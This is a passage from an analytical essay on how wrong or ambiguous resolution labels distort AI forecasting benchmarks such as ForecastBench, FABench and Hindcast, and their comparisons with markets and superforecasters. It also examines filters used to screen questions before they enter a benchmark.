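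| Benin | A source of about 65% of events stopped in June 2025, and ACLED is still looking for alternatives | Too low |

Late reports can flip a label. Suppose Brazil averages 500 events every 30 days and had 550 in the latest 30. On the first night, 95 of those are missing, so the program counts 455 and records a no. Three months later it counts 550 and changes the label to yes. Until then, forecasters who lean towards no score better than they should. Bastani and colleagues wait 50 days before adding a new model to the leaderboard, which is too short for all the Brazilian reports to arrive.

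Using the latest data eventually fixes the labels for Brazil, and for Nigeria if the replacement reports are as complete as the lost ones. It doesn't fix the labels for Somalia or Benin. If violence in Somalia had stayed constant, a comparison of July 2025 with the previous year would still have shown a large rise, and later downloads won't correct that unless somebody collects the missing reports. A benchmark builder can check ACLED's list of known gaps and leave out comparisons that span one of them.

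This matters for many questions. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions in ForecastBench's original question bank. But Karger and colleagues sampled equally from each source, so ACLED supplies only about a fifth of the dataset questions in a round.

### Share prices and Wikipedia tables

Data suppliers revise past closing prices when a company splits its shares, because otherwise the split would look like a crash. On 30 September 2024, Ryanair's US-listed shares split five for two. Wealth-Lab's *Wealth Data Split Error RYAAY* reports that its data service applied a two-for-one split by mistake and later corrected it. A pre-split price of $100 should have been adjusted to $40, but the error would have made it $50. If the shares then closed at $44, they had risen by 10%, but a program using the faulty data would have recorded a fall.

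In October 2026, J-Quants' *Data Correction History and Known issues* listed a similar correction to Japanese share prices. The service had used the wrong units when adjusting for some rights issues, in which a company offers new shares to its existing shareholders. Any supplier that adjusts prices can make this kind of mistake, though neither case involves Yahoo! Finance.

Correct adjustments to past prices can also give a question two answers. If a share closes at $100, pays a $2 dividend and later closes at $99, its closing price has fallen. A series adjusted for dividends changes the first price to about $98, so in that series the share has risen. A question about whether the share rose has to specify which series to use.

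Wikipedia tables raise a different problem because many of them show only the current state. Someone who opens the swimming records page in 2027 will see who holds the record then, which may not be who held it on 28 October 2025. Karger and colleagues' criteria for a question on chess ratings refer to the Wikipedia page "on the resolution date", which makes it clearer which version to use. But the label still depends on whether volunteers have copied the new ratings from the chess federation's monthly list by then. Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page, so a builder can store a link to the exact version used.

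### FABench's fixed answers

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in FABench, which they released in October 2026. Each question they generated has a named source, and the answer comes from that source's first official release. One question was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics released that estimate on 13 August, and later revisions don't affect the answer.

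Both numbers in this comparison are first estimates. If the threshold had been the revised figure for the first quarter, the question would have compared a first estimate with a more complete one.

For each answer, Wang and colleagues store the link, a quotation from the release and how they derived yes or no from it. The quotation lets an outside reader check the label years later, even if a statistics office has replaced the figure at the link. The researchers also read numerical results twice, which should catch a digit copied wrongly or a figure taken from the wrong row. A second reading won't reveal a problem with the source, and an AI model that does both readings could make the same mistake twice.

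Of the 292 candidate questions that AI agents wrote, the team released 254, discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved. FABench also includes 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket and uses Polymarket's own resolutions as their labels, so the benchmark doesn't resolve all its questions by the same rule.

### Nearly identical questions

Wang and colleagues also searched Polymarket for contracts on the same events as the questions their agents had written. They ran 249 keyword searches and found 21 matches, but only 2 had exactly the same rules as the agents' questions. The other 19 differed in the source used to settle the question or in what happens if the event is postponed.

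For example, one FABench question is whether the Seattle Seahawks would beat the New England Patriots on 9 September 2026. It stays unresolved if the game is postponed and not finished that day. A contract that waited for the rescheduled game would eventually resolve yes or no, so its price would include the chance of a win on a later date, which the FABench question excludes.

The choice of source can matter just as much. Another FABench question counts the days in July and August 2026 when Japan's defence ministry reported that North Korea had launched a confirmed or possible ballistic missile. A contract resolved from the South Korean military's reports could have a different total, because the two governments may disagree about what was launched.

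If two questions have different answers with probability d, their probabilities of yes differ by at most d. A perfect forecast of one is therefore a good forecast of the other when d is small. The expected penalty is at most d², or 0.0025 when d is 5%.

The penalty is small on average but can be large on a single question. Suppose Polymarket's price was 0.95 and its contract resolved yes, but the matching FABench question resolved no because its rules differed. The price's squared error would be 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. Averaged over the 54 FABench questions with a linked Polymarket price, this would add 0.017 to the market's Brier score, even though the traders were right about their own contract.

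A builder who finds two nearly identical questions shouldn't copy the label from one to the other without comparing their rules. The builder also shouldn't count them as two independent tests, since they will usually have the same answer. The builder can keep only one of them, or keep both with separate labels and group them when calculating confidence intervals.

### First release or latest data

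A label based on the first release tests how well a forecaster predicted the announcement, while one based on the latest data is usually a better measure of what happened. The choice between them affects which forecast is right, as well as the label.

Suppose a forecaster expects economic growth of 0.7%, the threshold is 0.6%, and the final figure has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The chance that the final figure exceeds the threshold is 69%. If the first estimate equals the final figure plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation, the first estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 points, and its chance of exceeding the threshold is 64%. An honest forecaster should therefore give a different probability depending on which figure resolves the question.

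The percentages swap if the agency's first estimate makes the best use of the available information and revisions reflect only what it learns afterwards. The final figure then varies more than the first. In both cases, the first and final figures would fall on opposite sides of the threshold about 23% of the time. Revisions that large are an assumption for this example, and many series have much smaller ones.

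Scoring forecasts against an agency's first published figure favours forecasters who know how the agency makes its early estimates, for example which surveys arrive late. Scoring against the latest figure favours those who understand the economy or the conflict itself, and may also favour a model trained on series downloaded from today's databases, which mostly contain revised values. A benchmark that compares AI systems with traders should use whichever figure settled the traders' contract.

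First-release labels are usually the better default for official statistics because everyone can know the rule in advance and the answer doesn't change. They work less well for ACLED, whose first count may be missing a large share of the events. A sensible compromise for ACLED is to fix the answer after a set delay. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists a question on whether ACLED would record 1,000 or more civilian deaths in India in the year to August 2023. The listed end date is 16 January 2024, four and a half months after the period closed. A delay of that length would cover the usual lag in Brazil, but not the year-long lag in Nigeria.

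The delay before labels are recorded should be the same for every round. If the labels always come from the latest data, a model from 2024 is scored against labels that have been through two years of revisions, while a new model may be scored against labels that are a few weeks old. A difference between their scores could then partly reflect the age of the data.

Whichever rule a builder chooses, someone has to save the data behind each label, because revisions can remove both the first figure and the figure that was current on the day of scoring from the live page. Some suppliers keep old versions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs an archive called ALFRED with past versions of many FRED series, and J-Quants lets some subscribers download the uncorrected version of a table that it has overwritten. ForecastBench's history of resolution files preserves old labels, but to check why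 a label changed, a reader also needs the values that the program compared.

A saved leaderboard is a poor substitute for saved labels because the scoring can change too. Dominus found that ForecastBench's leaderboard file contains Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and the Brier Index afterwards, under the same column names. For each dataset question, a builder should save both values, their units, the series identifier and the download time. If the first release and a later version are saved, anyone can calculate the labels from each and count how many differ.

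## Effects on comparisons with market prices and human forecasters

Many claims about AI forecasting are comparisons with a market price or with expert humans. A wrong label distorts such a comparison in proportion to the gap between the two forecasts, so it most affects forecasters who disagreed with the market.

### Scores relative to the market price

The market-adjusted score is a forecaster's squared error minus the market price's squared error on the same question. For a forecast p, a price m and a label y, it is

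(p − y)² − (m − y)².

A negative score means that the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the price is 0.65, a forecaster says 0.90, and the event happens. The score is 0.01 − 0.1225 = −0.1125. If the benchmark wrongly records a no, the score becomes 0.81 − 0.4225 = +0.3875, which is worse by 0.5. By the earlier formula for two forecasters, recording no for a true yes changes the score by 2(p − m). This error penalises forecasters who rightly went above the price and rewards those who wrongly went below it, while a forecaster who copied the price still scores 0. When the benchmark records yes for a true no, the change has the opposite sign.

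Rare random flips do little harm on average. By the formula for random flips derived earlier, reversing 2% of labels shrinks a forecaster's lead over the market by 4% if the forecaster and the price are equally sharp. Differences in sharpness matter more, because flips reduce the measured lead of forecasters who are rightly more confident than the market and increase it for those who are rightly less confident. If the true chance is 0.9 and the price is 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected lead of 0.0100 with correct labels and 0.0068 with 2% flips. If the true chance is 0.8 and the price is 0.9, the same flips raise the expected lead of a forecaster who says 0.8 from 0.0100 to 0.0124.

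ForecastBench uses this score for market questions on its tournament leaderboard and copies the labels from the platforms. The score uses the price on the day forecasts are due, but the prompt shows the price from ten days earlier. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 resolved questions and found a Brier score of 0.0767 for the newer price and 0.0843 for the older one. Copying the price in the prompt therefore only partly protects a forecaster from wrong labels. If the price rose from 0.60 to 0.70 in those ten days, labeling a yes outcome as no would improve the copier's score by 0.20.

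Some models copy the displayed price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted it exactly on 26 of 122 questions, with a median deviation of half a percentage point.

Subtracting the market's error can't change a ranking if everyone answers the same questions, because it changes every score by the same amount. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. The adjustment matters when forecasters answer different questions, as the AI systems and the superforecasters on ForecastBench did.

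### The 2026 parity finding

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

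The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy at the usual 0.05 level. But the tests could have missed a real difference, especially with few human forecasts.

The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the statistical extrapolation from them grows less reliable with time, and that results could shift as more questions resolved. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which fits parity better than AI superiority. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

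Alexander (2026) states the result more strongly in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, citing it as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the institute's post eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company mainly objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment normally has them discuss questions in teams. The company added that the institute hadn't examined whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly aggregate market prices.

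Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection about teamwork is sound. The comparison measures individual superforecasters' predictions, combined afterwards, rather than the best a team could do. The age of the baseline is harder to assess, because scoring everyone against the market corrects for differences in difficulty only if prices in 2024 and 2026 were equally hard to beat. If markets have improved, a lead of 0.017 over the price was easier to achieve in 2024.

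The published index can also be misleading, because a forecaster's score can change when its forecasts don't. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, gave market-question scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed, and Dominus found that their market-adjusted score had stayed almost the same. ForecastBench adds the market's average squared error across its whole question pool to that score before converting it to the Brier Index, and the average had risen by 37%. Harder questions would raise the average, but so would wrong labels on questions where the market was confident, and the index doesn't separate the two effects.

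### How much one label could matter

On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.0830 for their median forecast and 0.1003 for the market. The difference gives the superforecasters a market-adjusted score of −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi had a market-adjusted score of −0.0220 on a different set of questions. Only these two entries stood out as ahead of the market, and neither lead was significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested.

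Suppose the superforecasters had put one of those questions 0.25 above the price, the event happened, and the platform recorded a no. That label would have moved their mean by

2 × 0.25 / 57 = 0.0088,

about half their margin over the market. Correcting it would improve their score to −0.0261 and raise their index from 75.6 to 77.4, above Cassi's 76.6. If a wrong label of the same size had helped them instead, correcting it would lower their index to 73.8. Cassi's score would hardly change in either case, because it didn't answer that question.

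The conclusion that the superforecasters beat the market is even more fragile. If their forecast had differed from the market price by just 0.05 on one question where a resolution error favoured them, correcting that error would move the upper end of the interval past zero, assuming the interval shifts with the mean.

This calculation shows how sensitive the result is to one label. It is not evidence that such an error occurred. If 1% of labels were wrong, there would be a 44% chance of at least one error among the 57. But many errors would have little effect, because half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which often leaves little room for a large disagreement with the price.

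The choice of market price can matter more than a single label. On 56 market questions from the same 2024 round, Vaticinus Research found that the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.087, compared with 0.131 for the older price they had seen. That margin of 0.044 is more than twice the margin Dominus found with the newer price, although the two analyses didn't use exactly the same forecasts.

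Vaticinus Research also measured how much a forecast improves on predictions made from the market price alone. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats of log-likelihood per forecast, and frontier models added about 0.001. On the superforecasters' questions, the gap between the two groups was 0.087, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177. This is useful evidence that people can add something to a market price, but it comes from the same single round. The interval's lower limit is so close to zero that a wrong label could easily change whether the gap is significant.

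### Traders can predict the ruling

Even without copying mistakes, the market and an AI system may be predicting different things. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that when token holders settle disputes, a price reflects expectations about their ruling as well as about the event. The price can therefore be an accurate forecast of the ruling but a poor forecast of the event.

A Polymarket dispute in June 2026 shows how quickly a market price can diverge from the probability of the event itself. The market was on whether MicroStrategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by a given date. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that the price of "yes" rose to 81% within hours. Polymarket then posted a clarification that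 the answer depended on the date of confirmation rather than the date of the sale. The price fell to near zero, and a proposed resolution of "no" drew two disputes.

A trader who read the clarification could sell at once, while a model with a saved copy of the old rules might reasonably treat the company's filing as proof that the answer was yes.

ForecastBench's ten-day gap makes this kind of mismatch possible. If a clarification appears after the benchmark saves the question but before forecasts are due, the price used for scoring will reflect the new rules but the question text won't. If the model forecasts 0.95, the price is 0.02 and the market resolves no, the model's market-adjusted score on that question is +0.90. Over 57 questions, that one score adds 0.016 to the mean, nearly as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market.

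Systems that can search the web, as ForecastBench's tournament allows, may find the clarification themselves. A system can also pick up some of the traders' knowledge from the price without knowing the reason for that price. The superforecasters had the same help in 2024, since all 90 of their market questions came with a price.

Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison of professional forecasters and AI bots had a milder version of this imbalance. The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss the wording in the comments. Metaculus gave its own bots the title, background, criteria, fine print and a summary of the news, but the prompt did not include the professionals' discussion, which was private. If the professionals worked out how an administrator would read an unclear phrase, their advantage would count as forecasting accuracy.

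### Is predicting the ruling a forecasting skill?

There is a good case that predicting how Polymarket will interpret its rules is real forecasting, just as predicting how a court will interpret a contract is. Anyone who holds a Polymarket contract needs that forecast.

The opposing case is that most people who use forecasts don't hold the contract. An investor who wants to know whether MicroStrategy sold bitcoin in May gains nothing from a correct prediction that Polymarket will require confirmation by a certain date. Some of what traders know is also about the voters, not the rules. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited by The Defiant found that in roughly one in five disputes, at least one UMA voter had a financial stake in the contract. A trader who guessed how these voters would vote might make money without understanding the event any better.

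Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening, but because of unclear wording the platform will rule yes only 80% of the time if the event happens, and never if it doesn't. The chance of a yes ruling is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and the market price is also 0.76, while a model forecasts 0.95.

| What the label records | Model's expected market-adjusted score |
| --- | --- |
| The platform's ruling | +0.036 |
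| Whether the event happened | −0.036 |

The model is worse than the market at predicting the ruling and better at predicting the event, by the same amount. Predicting rulings is a narrower skill than people usually mean when they call an AI system a good forecaster. A benchmark can fairly compare a model with traders on rulings if the model is given the current rules. The result is weaker evidence of how well the model predicts events, particularly if much of the gap between the model and the traders comes from disputed or clarified markets.

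### Which comparisons are most exposed

A single wrong label matters most when there are few questions and the reported margin is small. The table compares some published margins with the effect of one flipped label. The bottom two rows use Metaculus's head-to-head score, which for a question that resolves yes is 100 × ln(bot forecast / professional forecast). If the bots forecast 0.9, the professionals forecast 0.8, and a question that should resolve yes is recorded as no, the bots' score on that question falls by 81 points.

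| Comparison | Questions at risk | Margin | Effect of one flipped label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters against the market | 57 | 0.0173 | 0.0088, if p − m = 0.25 |
| Cassi against superforecasters, market questions | 57 on the human side | 0.0047 | 0.0088, if p − m = 0.25 |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, spring 2026 | 99 | 1.25 points | 0.82 points |
| Metaculus bots against professionals, second quarter of 2025 | 93 | 20.03 points | 0.87 points |

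The professionals' lead in 2025 is secure because removing it would take about 23 flipped labels of this size, all to the bots' disadvantage. Two such labels could reverse the spring 2026 lead, but Metaculus had already judged that lead too small to be significant, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the newest lead for the professionals, which is even smaller at 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. One label could decide who came first that season, but wouldn't change the conclusion that the two teams were close.

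Comparing forecasters on different questions carries an extra risk, because a wrong label can change one side's score without affecting the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the superforecasters and the latest models on ForecastBench have no questions in common.

Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't remove this risk. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an unusual mix of easy and hard questions, and found that correcting for it would move their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The mix therefore seems to have had little effect, but the correction would leave any wrong labels in place.

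Small margins are less worrying when the outcomes are easy to verify. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, in which an AI system roughly matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. At a market price of 0.92, their score would have beaten the market's by only 0.0064. A wrong label would have put them 0.1536 behind, cancelling the gains from 24 similar decisions. However, the Federal Reserve announces its decisions publicly, so there is rarely anything to dispute.

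## Screening questions before they enter a benchmark

Most questions are harder to resolve than one about a Federal Reserve decision, so most benchmark builders remove doubtful questions before anyone forecasts. A filter can prevent only the errors that can be detected from the information it uses. For example, filtering questions by their number of traders can't prevent a scraper from later swapping yes and no.

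### Trading activity

The easiest filter to apply is a minimum level of trading. When choosing market questions for ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues prefer actively traded ones because they think these tend to be of higher quality. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues dropped Manifold and Polymarket questions that had attracted few forecasts or little money. Their raw data included questions that were ill-defined, overly personal or of interest to few people.

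A trading minimum could plausibly keep careless rulings on Manifold, where each question's creator decides the answer, out of a benchmark. If a hundred people have a stake in a question, somebody will probably complain about a wrong ruling, and a moderator may overturn it. With only three traders, the mistake is more likely to stand.

A heavily traded question can still be unclear. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, took only Manifold questions with at least 75 traders and still had to exclude some for ambiguity, personal references or reliance on inside information. One excluded question would resolve to whichever side had the most holders when the market closed. Another was about whether its creator would smoke weed before 2026, and a third was about someone's blind taste test of steak. The Polymarket question about Zelensky's suit attracted more than $200 million in trades and ended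 in a bitter dispute. Large stakes may even encourage disputes, because traders have more to gain from challenging an answer.

Trading minimums also help screen out questions with out-of-date market prices. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required enough trading on most days that each day's Polymarket price would reflect current opinion. An out-of-date price makes the market look like a worse forecaster than it is, even if every label is right.

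Li and colleagues used no such filter when they sampled 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 Polymarket markets. They argue that financial settlement already filters out ambiguous questions and forces precise criteria, but the suit market is a counterexample, since it was also settled with money. Precise criteria also couldn't have helped their models, which were given only the question. Douven likewise gave models only a statement made from the title, such as one that the Doomsday Clock would be at a minute or less before midnight by the end of January 2026. A builder who relies on the criteria to keep questions clear should include them in what the forecasters are given.

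### AI checks of wording

A language model can read each question and remove the unclear ones. Karger and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, following the approach of Halawi and colleagues. Their published counts of the question bank with and without invalid questions suggest that the filter removed very few.

| Source | All questions | Without invalid questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
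| Manifold | 405 | 372 |
| Metaculus | 722 | 722 |
| Polymarket | 915 | 914 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 18 | 19 |

The RAND count went up, so something besides the filter must have changed between the two counts. Manifold, where users write and resolve their own questions, lost 8% of its questions, while the other platforms lost almost none.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter filter. The researchers collected more than 500 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold and kept 242. GPT-4o checked that each question was about real events, that its criteria were clear and precise, and that its title matched the detailed text. The researchers had reviewed some questions by hand and used their comments to improve the prompts. The title check might have caught Manifold's unemployment question, whose title and criteria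 didn't match.

Both teams used OpenAI models from 2024 to screen questions from partly the same platforms, but one kept every Metaculus question and the other rejected more than half of its whole set. ForecastBench's preference for actively traded questions may explain some of the difference. But a filter's rejection rate seems to depend heavily on its instructions, so it is a poor measure of how many questions were bad.

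Paleka and colleagues generated pairs of related questions and had a model reject any pair in which the second question wasn't a true negation of the first. The same check would be useful for Autocast, because its builders reworded some questions in the negative and reversed their labels.

*FutureWorld* describes three filters, which check whether public evidence can settle a question, whether the outcome matters and whether the question is safe to publish. A question must pass all three, though the safety filter has no bearing on whether labels are correct. To save money, the model that applies the filters reads only the question and its description and does not search the web, so it can spot a vague phrase but may not notice that a source has stopped publishing.

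A question can also be too precise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes one from Daily Oracle, the benchmark generated from news articles, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A wording filter would probably accept it because the place, date and event are clear. But nobody would have thought to ask it in advance, and the detail suggests that the answer is yes. The paper estimates that more than 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific in this way, though it acknowledges that the judgement is subjective.

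### Agents that check the source

Bosse and colleagues used a more thorough process for the questions they generated in autumn 2025. They started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts. AI agents turned these into 14,073 rough questions, and other agents rewrote each one with background information and precise criteria. Four separate verifier agents with web access then assessed every question.

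| Verifier | What the agent assessed | Rating needed | Fault it could prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | Whether better research and judgement should produce a better forecast | "Great" | Mostly trivial questions; some missing answers |
| Ambiguity | Whether reasonable people would agree on the answer | "Great" | Contested rulings |
| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the answer | "Very certainly yes" | Missing answers and resolver mistakes |
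| Forecast | The probability of yes | None | None, since the team didn't apply a cutoff |

The quality and ambiguity verifiers rated questions "bad", "meh", "good" or "great". The quality prompt gives a coin toss as an example of a bad question and a contested election as a good one, because research into polls and trends can improve its forecast. On a good question, two good forecasters should also be able to differ by 20 percentage points without either being clearly wrong. One criterion concerns labels, and it required the agent to mark a question down if the relevant data might appear only after the resolution date.

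The agent used a checklist to confirm that each question defined its key terms, gave a year and time zone for every deadline, and distinguished "at least 50%" from "more than 50%". It also looked for technicalities that could make the question resolve contrary to its intent, and rated from 0 to 100 how clearly the source would settle the question. Kalshi's contract on the "top-ranked AI model" should have failed this ambiguity check because it didn't specify a ranking.

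The resolvability verifier was an agent that checked things a wording filter can't. It had to open the source, report the current value and confirm that any table or column mentioned in the criteria existed. If it couldn't open a page, a later agent with the same tools probably couldn't either. The verifier also considered whether the method for calculating the figure had changed recently, and whether a person could settle the question within ten minutes. A rating of "very certainly yes" meant a chance of success above 95%.

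The team had planned to drop questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but there were so few that they kept them.

Accepting only "great" questions meant discarding usable ones, since the ambiguity prompt describes a "good" question as having minor issues that most likely wouldn't lead to reasonable disagreement. This is acceptable when agents can write thousands of questions, but would be harder to justify for a benchmark that depends on a limited supply from Metaculus.

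Finally, the team grouped questions with similar text and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, look for duplicates within each group. That left 1,499 questions, or 10.7% of the original 14,073. Another model later compared 180 pairs of questions on the same topics and found no duplicates, but four pairs were about essentially the same events with small changes such as a different date or threshold.

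External forecasting experts rated 149 questions. They accepted 112 (75.2%), judged 25 (16.8%) resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but this must be a misprint, because only 112 fits both the total and the percentage.

The 95% interval for the share of flawed questions runs from about 5% to 14%, which is high for a set that had passed such strict checks. A flawed question can still get a correct label, since a vague deadline doesn't affect the label if the event clearly happened months earlier. But two of the three unanswerable questions in the team's hand check relied on sources that didn't publish the required figure, a flaw the resolvability verifier should have caught.

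Some accepted questions also required proof that something obscure had not happened. One was about whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for the East Africa extension of Blue-Raman, a submarine cable, by the end of 2025. Bosse and colleagues point out that a lack of news is good evidence against a US attack on Greenland, but not against a technical or bureaucratic step that few outlets would report. A verifier could check for this problem by considering what evidence would establish a "no".

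### Filters that use the outcome

A builder can apply all the filters above before anyone knows the answer. In a backtest, the builder can also screen questions by how they turned out. This can remove wrong labels, but also the events that were hardest to predict.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether reading old Reddit posts helps a language model forecast, so it needed markets that Reddit users had discussed. Of 7,913 Polymarket markets, 3,427 had resolved yes or no. For each of these, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B ran five searches for each side and scored the results: +2 for explicit evidence, +1 for weak evidence, 0 for irrelevant posts and −1 for contrary evidence. It then compared the two sides and rated the market "strong", "weak" or "none".

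The team kept only the markets rated "strong", which the paper defines as having explicit, specific evidence for the side that won, so the rule depends on the outcome. The paper also calls the final rating a measure of evidence quality, so a few markets with posts favouring the losing side may have got through.

To see the problem, suppose the builder applies a simplified version of this rule to 1,000 markets, keeping only those where Reddit favoured the side recorded as the winner. Reddit favoured the true winner in 800 of the markets, and 2% of the labels are reversed at random.

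| | Kept | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected result, correct label | 784 | 0 |
| Expected result, wrong label | 0 | 16 |
| Surprise, correct label | 0 | 196 |
| Surprise, wrong label | 4 | 0 |

Screening lowers the share of wrong labels from 2% to 0.5%, but it also removes about 12 correctly labeled surprises for every wrong label. The four remaining errors all improve the scores of forecasters who followed Reddit.

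The filter can also reverse a ranking. A forecaster who always gives Reddit's favourite a probability of 0.8 would have a Brier score of 0.160 on all 1,000 markets with correct labels, compared with 0.196 for an overconfident one who always says 0.99. On the markets that pass the filter, the first scores 0.040 and the second 0.0001, which is almost perfect.

The real benchmark was harder than that, and models with access to Reddit picked the right side in only 51% to 73% of its markets. When Qwen3-32B made forecasts, it found strong evidence for an average of 100 of the 216 markets in the final set. It may have found more support during the selection because it had been given the outcome, although it also ran different searches.

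Ye and colleagues then balanced the outcomes. Of the resolved markets, 83% had resolved no, but the final set has 106 yes and 110 no answers. This prevents a model from doing well by always predicting no, but it makes good probabilities look wrong. A market that resolved yes was almost five times as likely to enter the final set as one that resolved no. If selection depended only on the outcome, the selection formula used earlier for missing answers implies that events with a true chance of 10% would appear to happen about 35% of the time, so accurate market prices would look much too low.

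*Forecast-Dojo* uses a filter that can instead raise the share of mislabeled questions. It removes events if the market was already nearly certain of the recorded outcome, because such questions are trivial, but keeps them if the recorded outcome contradicts the market. Suppose 1,000 markets have an accurate price of 0.98 and 2% of labels are reversed. The filter removes about 961 markets with a yes label and leaves 39 with a no label. About half of those 39 are real surprises and the other half are mislabels, so the error rate in this group rises from 2% to 50%.

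A builder can avoid this by dropping every market with an extreme price, whichever way it resolved. *Forecast-Dojo* also has a safer alternative to Hindcast's rule. It keeps questions for which its news archive contains enough evidence for an informed forecast, whether or not that evidence favours the winning outcome.

Outcomes are more useful for checking labels than for judging the quality of the evidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a test set that began with 1,000 generated questions. The researchers kept a question only if xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, using a search tool, answered it correctly in at least three of five attempts. This removed 15% of the questions. Because the model could search for the outcome, a question about a surprising event could pass if the news had covered it. The filter would also have removed questions whose correct answers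 were hard to find, and kept any errors that Grok shared with the question writer. Further checks, including a manual review, reduced the set to 302.

### The costs of strict screening

Strict screening often leaves a few hundred questions, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | Screening | Questions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | None beyond Polymarket's settlement | 3,000, sampled from over 600,000 |
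| ForecastBench market questions, 2024 | Preference for active trading, light wording filter | 2,027 |
| Bosse and colleagues | Top ratings from three verifiers, no duplicates | 1,499 of 14,073 |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* | Answer lookup, date limit, manual review | 302 of 1,000 |
| Douven | At least 75 traders, manual exclusions | 254 |
| Paleka and colleagues, platform questions | AI wording check | 242 of over 500 |
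| Hindcast | Support on Reddit, balanced outcomes and topics | 216 of 3,427 |

Doubts about quality explain only part of these reductions. Halawi and colleagues cut their set from 48,754 questions to 5,516, but about 15,000 of the originals weren't yes-or-no questions, and the team discarded any that opened before and closed after the date separating its training and test data.

It can be hard to find questions that meet several requirements at once. Douven also looked at Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus but found too few suitable questions on any of them. Only 94 of the 254 questions in the final set resolved after the training cutoffs of all 15 models, so the main analysis used those 94.

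A small set of correctly labelled questions can be worse at separating forecasters than a larger set with some wrong labels. In the earlier example, every event has an 80% chance, one forecaster always says 0.8 and another always says 0.7. With 300 correctly labelled questions, the better forecaster's expected lead is 0.010, which is 2.2 times its standard deviation. With 3,000 questions and 2% random flips, the lead shrinks to 0.0076 but is 5.1 times its standard deviation. The smaller set does better only if the flip rate in the larger set exceeds about 5.5%. This holds only for random, independent errors. If the wrong labels mostly favour one kind of forecaster, adding questions won't help.

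Screening can also change a benchmark's mix of topics. After ForecastBench's wording filter, sports made up 51% of its Polymarket questions but 2% of those from Metaculus, so a minimum based on trading volume could easily fill a benchmark with sports. ForecastBench counters this by sampling evenly across sources and, as far as possible, across topics. Hindcast also aims for a range of topics, but Reddit users discuss sports and trading far more than company news or weather.

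The loosely and strictly screened sets cover very different topics. Among the later markets in Li and colleagues' sample, 16% were about sport, 4% about politics and 2% about geopolitics, while half fell into a residual category. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 46% of questions were about regulation, US government policy or international security. Much of this difference comes from their sources, since Li and colleagues drew on Polymarket and Bosse and colleagues drew on news articles and company forecasts.

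Making a question easier to resolve can also change its meaning. The rewriting prompt used by Bosse and colleagues suggests replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. People would be more likely to agree on the answer, but a blockade or an invasion that began with a cyberattack might not count, which makes the new question less useful to someone who wants to know about war.

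### Whether screening improves labels

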